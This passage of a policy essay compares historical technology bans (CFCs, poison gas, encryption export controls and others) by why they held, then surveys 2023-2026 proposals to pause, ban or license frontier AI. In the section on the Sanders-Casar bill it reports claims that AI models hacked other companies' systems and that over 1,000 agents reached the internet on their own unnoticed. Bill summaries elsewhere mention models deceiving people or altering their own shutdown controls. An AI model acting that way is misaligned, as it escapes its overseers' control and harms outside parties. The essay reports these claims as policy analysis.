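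The controls worked through a chokepoint, since American firms supplied more than half of the world's information technology. But software is much harder to contain than equipment. Anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost and send it abroad over a telephone line, and a disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, with much longer keys than the rules allowed. The program soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann but never brought charges. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan.

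The rule's scope had also become hard to define. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence for a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, argued in court that publishing code was free speech. He won twice, but the government changed its rules before a larger panel of judges could rehear the case.

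Foreign companies filled the gap left by the American export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, 22 percent more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. According to the survey, the German firm Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey.

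But the number of products does not show how many people used them. The National Research Council's committee found in 1996 that few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software, and that some of the stand-alone encryption products were poor. One British program accepted a one-character key. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, although the major powers had strong codes of their own. It could not say by how much, because few Americans used encryption either.

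The government looked for a compromise before giving up. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while officials kept a copy of every key. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and few people wanted it anyway. Officials then offered looser export limits to companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. In late 1996 the president moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules, and in 1998 the government relaxed its limits on 56-bit products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, report that 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to remove most of the limits. In September 1999 the administration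 announced that it would remove them itself.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the retreat mainly to the internet, which made encryption essential to commerce and information harder to contain. They also point to free software written by volunteers in many countries, which did not fit rules that assumed every program had an identifiable manufacturer. This explanation is incomplete, since according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, nobody knows the decisive reason the government dropped its plan for storing keys.

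Barnett and colleagues wrote that the United States gave up within five years. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the method that now secures internet commerce, had opposed the controls, yet he and Landau judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. So the controls failed only after the technology and its market had changed. They also left connections open to attack, because browsers and websites kept the weak methods that exporters once had to use. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker could force a connection to use one of these methods. At first, 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

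### The cases side by side

The table compares thirteen rules. "Benefit forgone" means what the people bound by the rule thought they were giving up. "Substitute" means a less harmful product or method that did most of the same job when the rule began. "Penalty" covers any serious consequence of breaking the rule or staying outside it, including retaliation and lost trade.

| Rule | Benefit forgone | Substitute | Capable actors | Chokepoint | Breaches easy to see | Clear rule | Penalty | Way to revise | Kept | Worth having |
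|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Small | No | Few | Federal grants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| US supersonic ban, from 1973 | Unclear | Yes | Few | Aviation regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | At first |
| CFC phase-out, from 1987 | Large | Partly | Few firms, many countries | Producers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
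| Blinding lasers, from 1995 | Small | Yes | Several | None | No | Mostly | Weak | Weak | Yes | Probably |
| Gas shells, 1899 ban | Large | No | Several | None | Yes | No | Weak | No | No | Little effect |
| Gas in the Second World War, 1925 ban | Small | Yes | Several | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Submarine attacks, 1930 and 1936 rules | Large | No | Several | None | Yes | No | Weak | No | No | Little effect |
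| Heritable genome editing | Small | Usually | Many | Fertility clinics | No | Mostly | Varies | Varies | Mostly | Yes, so far |
| US drug approval, from 1962 | Large | Sometimes | Many | Access to the market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| US block on mitochondrial donation, from 2015 | Small | Partly | Few | Drug regulator | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weak | Mostly | Doubtful |
| US pause on risky virus research, 2014–17 | Disputed | Partly | Few | Federal grants | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by grantees | Unknown |
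| Modified crops on EU farms, from 1999 | Moderate | Yes | Few | Seed approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Doubtful |
| US encryption exports, 1990s | Large | No | Many | American software firms | No | No | Only for Americans | Weak | No | Disputed |

Several entries are debatable. Gas proved to be of little use in the First World War, but commanders in 1915 expected more from it, and that expectation tested the rule. CFCs get "partly" for a substitute because only some of their uses had one in 1987. The 1974 pause gets "no" for a penalty because the scientists' letter contained no threats, though a scientist who ignored it would have lost some standing among colleagues.

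The last column contains the least certain judgments. Drug approval gets "probably" because Peltzman's estimate of the drugs lost to the approval rule must be weighed against the unproven drugs that sold for years without one. For encryption, outsiders can see much of the commercial cost but not the value of the intercepted messages. Blinding lasers get only "probably" because nobody knows how many soldiers would have lost their sight without the ban.

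### Three explanations

People kept ten of the thirteen rules, at least mostly, which is evidence against the claim that bans simply fail. The CFC phase-out is the clearest counterexample, because it removed a product in use around the world. Counting every ban that eventually fails as a failure would include even forty years of effective export controls.

A better explanation is that bans hold only where nobody much wants the forbidden thing. This fits blinding lasers, heritable editing and gas in the Second World War, which the people bound by the rules could give up without losing much. It also fits the three failures, where generals, admirals and software companies each expected to lose a great deal by obeying.

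CFCs are a partial exception to the pattern that bans succeed when demand is low. Demand for CFCs fell as substitutes appeared, but the Montreal Protocol had encouraged many of those substitutes, so the fall was partly a result of the ban. Someone who measured demand only at the end would wrongly conclude that the ban had been easy from the start.

Drug approval is a stronger counterexample. Most drugs that enter human testing are never approved, and companies do not sell them, although some would have found buyers, as unproven drugs did before 1962. Companies obey because they would lose access to pharmacies and insurers if they broke the rule.

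This suggests that bans hold where others can detect a breach and penalize it. CFCs, drugs, supersonic flight and gas in the Second World War all fit this pattern. The failure to restrict encryption fits too, because nobody could stop a program from crossing a border and American law had little hold over foreign programmers.

Two cases count against this explanation. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections or any penalty beyond disgrace. The submarine rules broke down even though sinkings were impossible to hide and Germany expected them to provoke an American declaration of war.

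The two explanations work better together. Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain *G*, others detect the breach with probability *p*, and detection costs the violator *L*. Breaking the rule then pays when

G > p × L

The gain from breaking the ban on blinding lasers was so small that even a slight risk of disgrace outweighed it. Violations of the submarine rules were almost certain to be detected, but the gain looked larger than the penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes reduced the gain from cheating and trade limits increased the penalty. The gain from evading encryption controls rose with internet commerce, while the chance of being caught fell as programs became easier to copy.

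The formula is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because nobody measured these quantities at the time. It also leaves out motives other than gain. Some of the scientists who stopped in 1974 did so because they thought it was right, and the Saami and environmental groups that joined one of the protests described below had nothing to sell.

The number of capable actors matters because each has to decide to comply. If each of five actors has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking a rule, there is a 90 percent chance that none will. With 100 actors, the chance falls to 13 percent. How much a single breach matters depends on whether the harm can spread. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk and left other countries' bans in place, whereas one leak of a contagious virus could defeat the purpose of a rule that everyone else had kept.

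None of these explanations shows which rules were worth keeping, because the same features make people obey a rule whether or not it is good. The American block on mitochondrial donation, the European halt on growing modified crops and the later years of the supersonic ban all held, though their value is doubtful. Each had a chokepoint and a penalty but no working way for new evidence to change the rule.

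A procedure for revision matters most when people adopt a rule before they understand the danger, as they did with recombinant DNA. Some rules don't need one. Governments have never needed to loosen the 1925 ban on poison gas, because nothing they have learned since has made the gas less cruel.

### Larger collections of cases

Thirteen rules are too few to support firm conclusions, and most of them are famous. In an online comment, Maas said that a preliminary list of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned had about 160 candidate cases. The list includes possible reasons for each case and a rating, which Maas calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was. Many of the cases still needed much more analysis.

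Most entries of this kind are not bans. The essay in Verfassungsblog groups delays by cause, and several involve no rule at all. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Electric cars matched petrol cars' share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among officials.

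Maas acknowledges that such a list can count a poor investment as restraint. It can also leave out decisions that officials made out of caution, because people tend to assume that a project a government dropped would never have worked.

One way to tell whether an abandoned technology was worth having is to ask whether anyone else kept using it. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nearly all the countries that built the bomb have kept it at great expense, so the others probably gave up something of value. But their reasons varied, from treaty commitments to cost. By Maas's own account, concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only a few of the cases on the list.

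Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked more narrowly whether protests had ever helped to restrain a technology that powerful interests wanted. The question came from a book by Mustafa Suleyman, who argued that useful technologies spread by default and that past attempts to contain them had failed in the long run. One example was the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727. Harrison replied that containment can last for centuries before it fails.

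Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and then estimated how much protest had raised the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Increase in probability from protests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to dimming sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| European halt on approving modified crops | 30 to 50 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
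| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These are informed guesses. Harrison disclosed having taken part in protests against AI and warned that the research might have missed important facts. A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI Activism* also found a flaw in its original measure of influence, which subtracted the chance of the outcome without protests from 100 percent and so assumed that protests made the outcome certain. If protests had raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent, the original measure would have given 60 points instead of 20. The essay now defines influence as the difference between the chances of the outcome with and without protests.

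A larger problem is that Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and where protest might have mattered, so the table leaves out movements that achieved nothing. It can suggest that protest sometimes works, but not how often. It also doesn't cover whether the protesters were right, and another commenter thought that many of them, including opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, were wrong.

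Germany's nuclear phase-out is still useful evidence that a ban can hold where people want the product. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, large protests and the threat of losing state elections led Angela Merkel's government to reverse course. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. Other sources of electricity made the closures possible, much as substitutes made the CFC ban possible, but the companies still lost a great deal.

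The SCoPEx case fits the usual pattern better. Harvard researchers had planned a flight in Sweden to test equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that they cancel it, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. A university could give up a small experiment with no immediate profit much more easily than a company could give up a successful product.

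### Progress after a pause

A temporary ban, unlike a permanent one, may lead to a rush of progress when it ends. Suppose a government stops people from improving a machine for five years, while the parts needed to build it keep getting better. Once the ban ended, engineers could use all the better parts at once, and five years of progress might arrive in a few months. That could leave less time to deal with new dangers than steady progress would have. People who worry about this call the stored-up potential "overhang".

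*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress in search of past examples. The graphs came from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies by the group. To count as an example, a graph had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back towards the trend.

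Only land speed records came close. The Second World War interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947, and made little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Records then rose quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. Record attempts also received little money, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted the jet engine sooner.

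The delay in optical cables had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three improvements at the same time, although the pause and rapid return to the trend had seemed to fit even better. The US government lifted its ban on alcohol completely in 1933, and Americans drank less afterward than they had before Prohibition began in 1920. This gives no sign of a sudden fall in the cost of making alcohol, though the author could not find data on the cost itself.

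AI Impacts offers three reasons why such surges may be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to end. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields during a ban, and the workers are slow to return. The banned technology's components may also improve more slowly if it was one of their main uses.

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA supports the point that bans rarely end completely, although AI Impacts wrongly describes it as covering every such experiment. If governments rarely lift bans completely, the graphs contain few examples of what happens when they do, so the search's failure to find a surge is weak evidence that one would not follow.

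Encryption may be an exception that the search missed. Computers became much faster and the internet grew while the export limits were in force. Kehl and colleagues describe a rapid expansion of secure online banking, shopping and medical records in the years after the government lifted them. This could be catch-up growth, but the internet was also growing very quickly, and they do not estimate how much strong encryption people would have used without the controls.

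Whether progress surges after a pause also affects how much is lost. Suppose a technology improves by 10 percent a year and a government stops work on it for five years. If progress then resumes at the old rate, the technology will always be about 38 percent worse than it would have been without the pause. If engineers catch up, that loss disappears, but the changes arrive quickly. So if AI Impacts is right, a pause is less likely to end in a dangerous burst of progress and more likely to cause a permanent loss.

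## Proposals to ban, pause or license frontier AI

Since 2023, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed a permanent ban on the most capable AI systems, several kinds of pause, and rules requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. Other proposals would only ask companies to disclose risks or hire auditors. The table lists the main ones. Any American bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

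| Proposal | Kind of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Six-month moratorium | No leading developer stopped |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition with conditions for lifting it | 71,390 signatures by July 2026, no legal force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Approval before release | Introduced September 2025 |
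| Data center bill (Sanders) | Moratorium on construction | Sent to a Senate committee, March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Franklin) | Disclosure and audits | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Prohibition, moratorium and approval | Introduced September 2026 |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Government power to block a release | No public text by mid-September 2026 |
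| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Conditional ban and licences | Still a plan in late September 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary audits | Signed September 2026, auditors due by 31 December |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Court order to halt development | Filed November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure and risk management for frontier models | In force, with some other duties delayed |

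### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause some of their work for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, says in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that the request covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Companies could continue other research and keep selling existing products. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no government did.

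The biologists of 1974 asked for restraint in their own work and proposed a meeting to review the pause. The 2023 letter called for a pause of a set length, and most of the people whose work it would have halted did not sign it. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Some company leaders have since said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects their remarks. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. He had just called stopping the technology untenable, but on the grounds that nobody could make authoritarian states stop, so the two remarks are compatible.

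The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, *Statement on Superintelligence*, goes further than its first by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the appeal on 22 October 2025.

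Nobody has the job of deciding when those conditions hold. Scientists have no agreed way to register a consensus, and the statement doesn't specify how much public support is enough. Proposals to wait for a social consensus on heritable genome editing have the same gap. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). On that reading, the statement describes a conditional approval regime without an authority to run it.

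The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because someone can want regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race.

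In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to restrict AI through the data centers it depends on. The bill would stop the construction of new data centers until lawmakers pass a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. U.S. Congress records list it as referred to the Senate commerce committee. Companies could still train models in existing data centers. Ending the moratorium would depend on Congress, which has struggled to pass much milder AI laws.

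### Three regimes in one bill

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines three forms of restraint.

| Target | Form | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibition | Only through a new law |
| Advanced AI, at first | Moratorium | When a new federal department has its staff and clear rules |
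| Advanced AI, afterwards | Conditional approval | Separately for each applicant |

The permanent ban's reach depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released with their first announcement on 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. The bill itself is narrower, covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

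| Text | Whom the system must outperform | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | All humans, significantly | Essentially all |
| Hardin, press release for the statement | All humans | Most |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Humans, and matching them is enough | A broad range |
| The bill, as described by Stan | Humans | Most |

Suppose there were 100 cognitive tasks. A system as good as an ordinary adult at 40 of them might count as superintelligent under the summary. To count under the bill, it would have to outperform people at more than 50, and under the 2025 statement it would have to outperform the best human expert at nearly all of them. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and AI models already outperform average people at many tasks. The summary also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to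 reach the forbidden level, so a company could not escape the ban by switching off some of a model's abilities.

A second definition covers any system, whatever its general ability, that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September summary gave overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government as an example.

The moratorium instead applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 percent of full speed, they would reach that threshold in about 29 days. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the moratorium would apply to models as large as the best of 2023.

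The threshold works much like the 1973 speed limit on civil aircraft. A developer can calculate before training whether the rule applies, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The threshold also applies however safe a model's design is, just as the speed limit applied however quiet an aircraft was.

The moratorium would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The American pause on risky virus research also ended when the government adopted a policy, years later than officials had expected. A president hostile to AI could prolong the moratorium by leaving the department's posts empty. A president friendly to the industry could end it with weak rules, because the bill requires clear rules but no finding that the technology is safe.

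Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to file plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials could object to the plans before a company had spent its money, as the FDA can when drug companies submit their trial plans.

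Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. If officials interpreted "deceive" literally, the ban could cover models already on sale. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary treats the ability to self-modify as a warning sign for officials to watch, which would be much less strict than a ban.

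A person who broke or tried to evade the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

### The case for and against the bill

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites recent incidents to support the ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. By the sponsors' account, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took almost two weeks to notice.

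The sponsors also cited the companies' own promises: OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" of technology it could not operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Those promises depended on a model's capabilities and safeguards, while the moratorium would apply to every large model, so the bill would not enforce them directly. Casar argued more generally that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

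Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games."

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) argues that the benefits of AI are already tangible while the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. It adds that China would not stop, so a ban would give China the lead without removing the danger. President Trump also describes AI as a race, and told the United Nations later in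 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it.

The sponsors' answer to the argument about China is to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the moratorium would begin whether or not any other country had agreed to one. Until another country joined, the United States would be stopping alone, and in Gan's model of two rival countries, a leader that does so loses ground. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill, and it is unlikely to pass.

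Even some allies had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the bill appeared.

### A narrower ban, a British bill and a lawsuit

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California. The act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves, with each version helping to build a better one, and models that autonomously change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity.

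Khanna's proposed agency would license the training and deployment of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent auditors would work inside each laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled a safeguard or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

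Khanna's proposal names an activity, self-improvement, so it does not have to define human-level ability. But engineers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, so the bill would need to define how much help counts as self-improvement. Khanna based the proposal on talks with safety organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from company executives. He has also called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

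A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. The nonprofits have to persuade a court to stop the companies, whereas a licensing law would require the companies to justify going ahead.

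### Permission, or only a power to object

The proposal most like drug approval is a year older than the Sanders and Casar bill. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the act would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release. The department would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, possibly including nationalisation, a provision the magazine calls ominous.

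Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost ten months to reach it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved, so revisions could be slow to follow changes in how companies train their models.

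Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a milder bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing included a similar power to block releases.

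A power to block releases is weaker than an approval rule, because a company may release its model unless officials act, as drug companies could with new drugs under the 1938 law. The government would also have to defend its decision in court with evidence that the developer probably understood better. The senators had not decided who would run the safety tests. If companies had to submit every advanced model for testing and wait for the results, the system would be much closer to an approval rule.

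### Disclosure and voluntary promises

Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a disclosure bill, on 23 July 2026 with a Democratic cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements including reports on serious incidents, independent audits, plans for managing risk, and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Larger developers would have greater duties. None of these requirements would by itself let the government stop a release. Obernolte argues that Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and Franklin wants to spare start-ups by covering only the few companies with the most powerful models.

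The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is milder still. According to Common Dreams, it would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must already test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it. The Sanders and Casar bill would use the same threshold to trigger a moratorium.

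Reporting rules work only if companies recognise what they must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty to report depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

The EU's recent delay affects the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Companies must have these systems checked against the rules before selling them, and in most cases they do the checking themselves. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty for frontier models stayed in place.

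The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they have those standards to audit against. The accord leaves each company to decide when to release a model.

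Federal rules could also weaken existing ones. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must replace state laws because companies find a patchwork costly and confusing. But a California law already calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement it faster. If Congress replaced that law with only a disclosure requirement, AI companies could have fewer obligations than they do now.

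## Whether those conditions hold for frontier AI

A pause or a licensing rule for frontier AI would require companies to give up far more than the ban on blinding lasers required of armies. Other rules that demanded a large sacrifice, such as the CFC phase-out and drug approval, held because breaking them was costly and hard to hide. Companies need advanced chips to train large models, which gives regulators a physical point of control. But a secret training run is harder to detect than a supersonic flight, and the tests for approving a model are less reliable than drug trials.

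### What a pause would cost

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. The company has also filed to sell shares to the public, so a halt would soon cost ordinary shareholders money too. Customers would also lose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR warns that workers may well overestimate the effect, but they clearly think they would miss the tools.

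The military value is harder to estimate. In 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and armies and intelligence agencies want that ability.

A pause on training, like the one the 2023 letter requested, would leave existing models on sale, so they could partly substitute for newer ones. A hospital that uses a model to read scans would keep it. An older model is a much poorer substitute for a company or an army whose rival has a newer one, because they need to keep up with their rivals. If every developer stopped at once, that disadvantage would disappear. Similarly, each side in the Second World War could do without poison gas as long as the other did.

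### Chips and copies

Few organisations can train a frontier model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) expected rising costs to favour a small number of dominant firms, though they noted that more efficient methods could let smaller ones in.

Smugglers have weakened the chokepoint. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News. But chips are much harder to smuggle in useful numbers than an encryption program was, because they can't be copied. Someone with 1,000 smuggled chips would need about 290 days to reach the Sanders and Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

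Models themselves are easy to copy. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* No government can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. A pause that bound only the leading American companies would keep their next models off the market, while open-weight models caught up with their current ones within months.

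### Where the line falls

A threshold measured in training operations is a clear rule, but a ban on superintelligence or self-improvement would not be, because the proposals define superintelligence differently and self-improvement is a matter of degree. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. A law against self-improvement would have to specify whether that share is allowed.

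Anthropic has tried to draw such a line for itself. Its safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development, which the company updated before its August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Since METR could not settle the question even with extensive confidential data, a prosecutor facing a hostile company would struggle to do so.

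Compute thresholds have a different weakness. They become outdated as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Speed matters because an AI model may be obsolete in less than the eighteen months the NIH took to loosen its recombinant DNA rules after the Falmouth workshop.

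### Seeing a breach and punishing it

Frontier training runs are large enough to leave traces. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies renting out computing power could notice these runs, and that regulators might measure spending on equipment and energy. From outside, though, a data center training a new model may look much like one running an existing model for customers.

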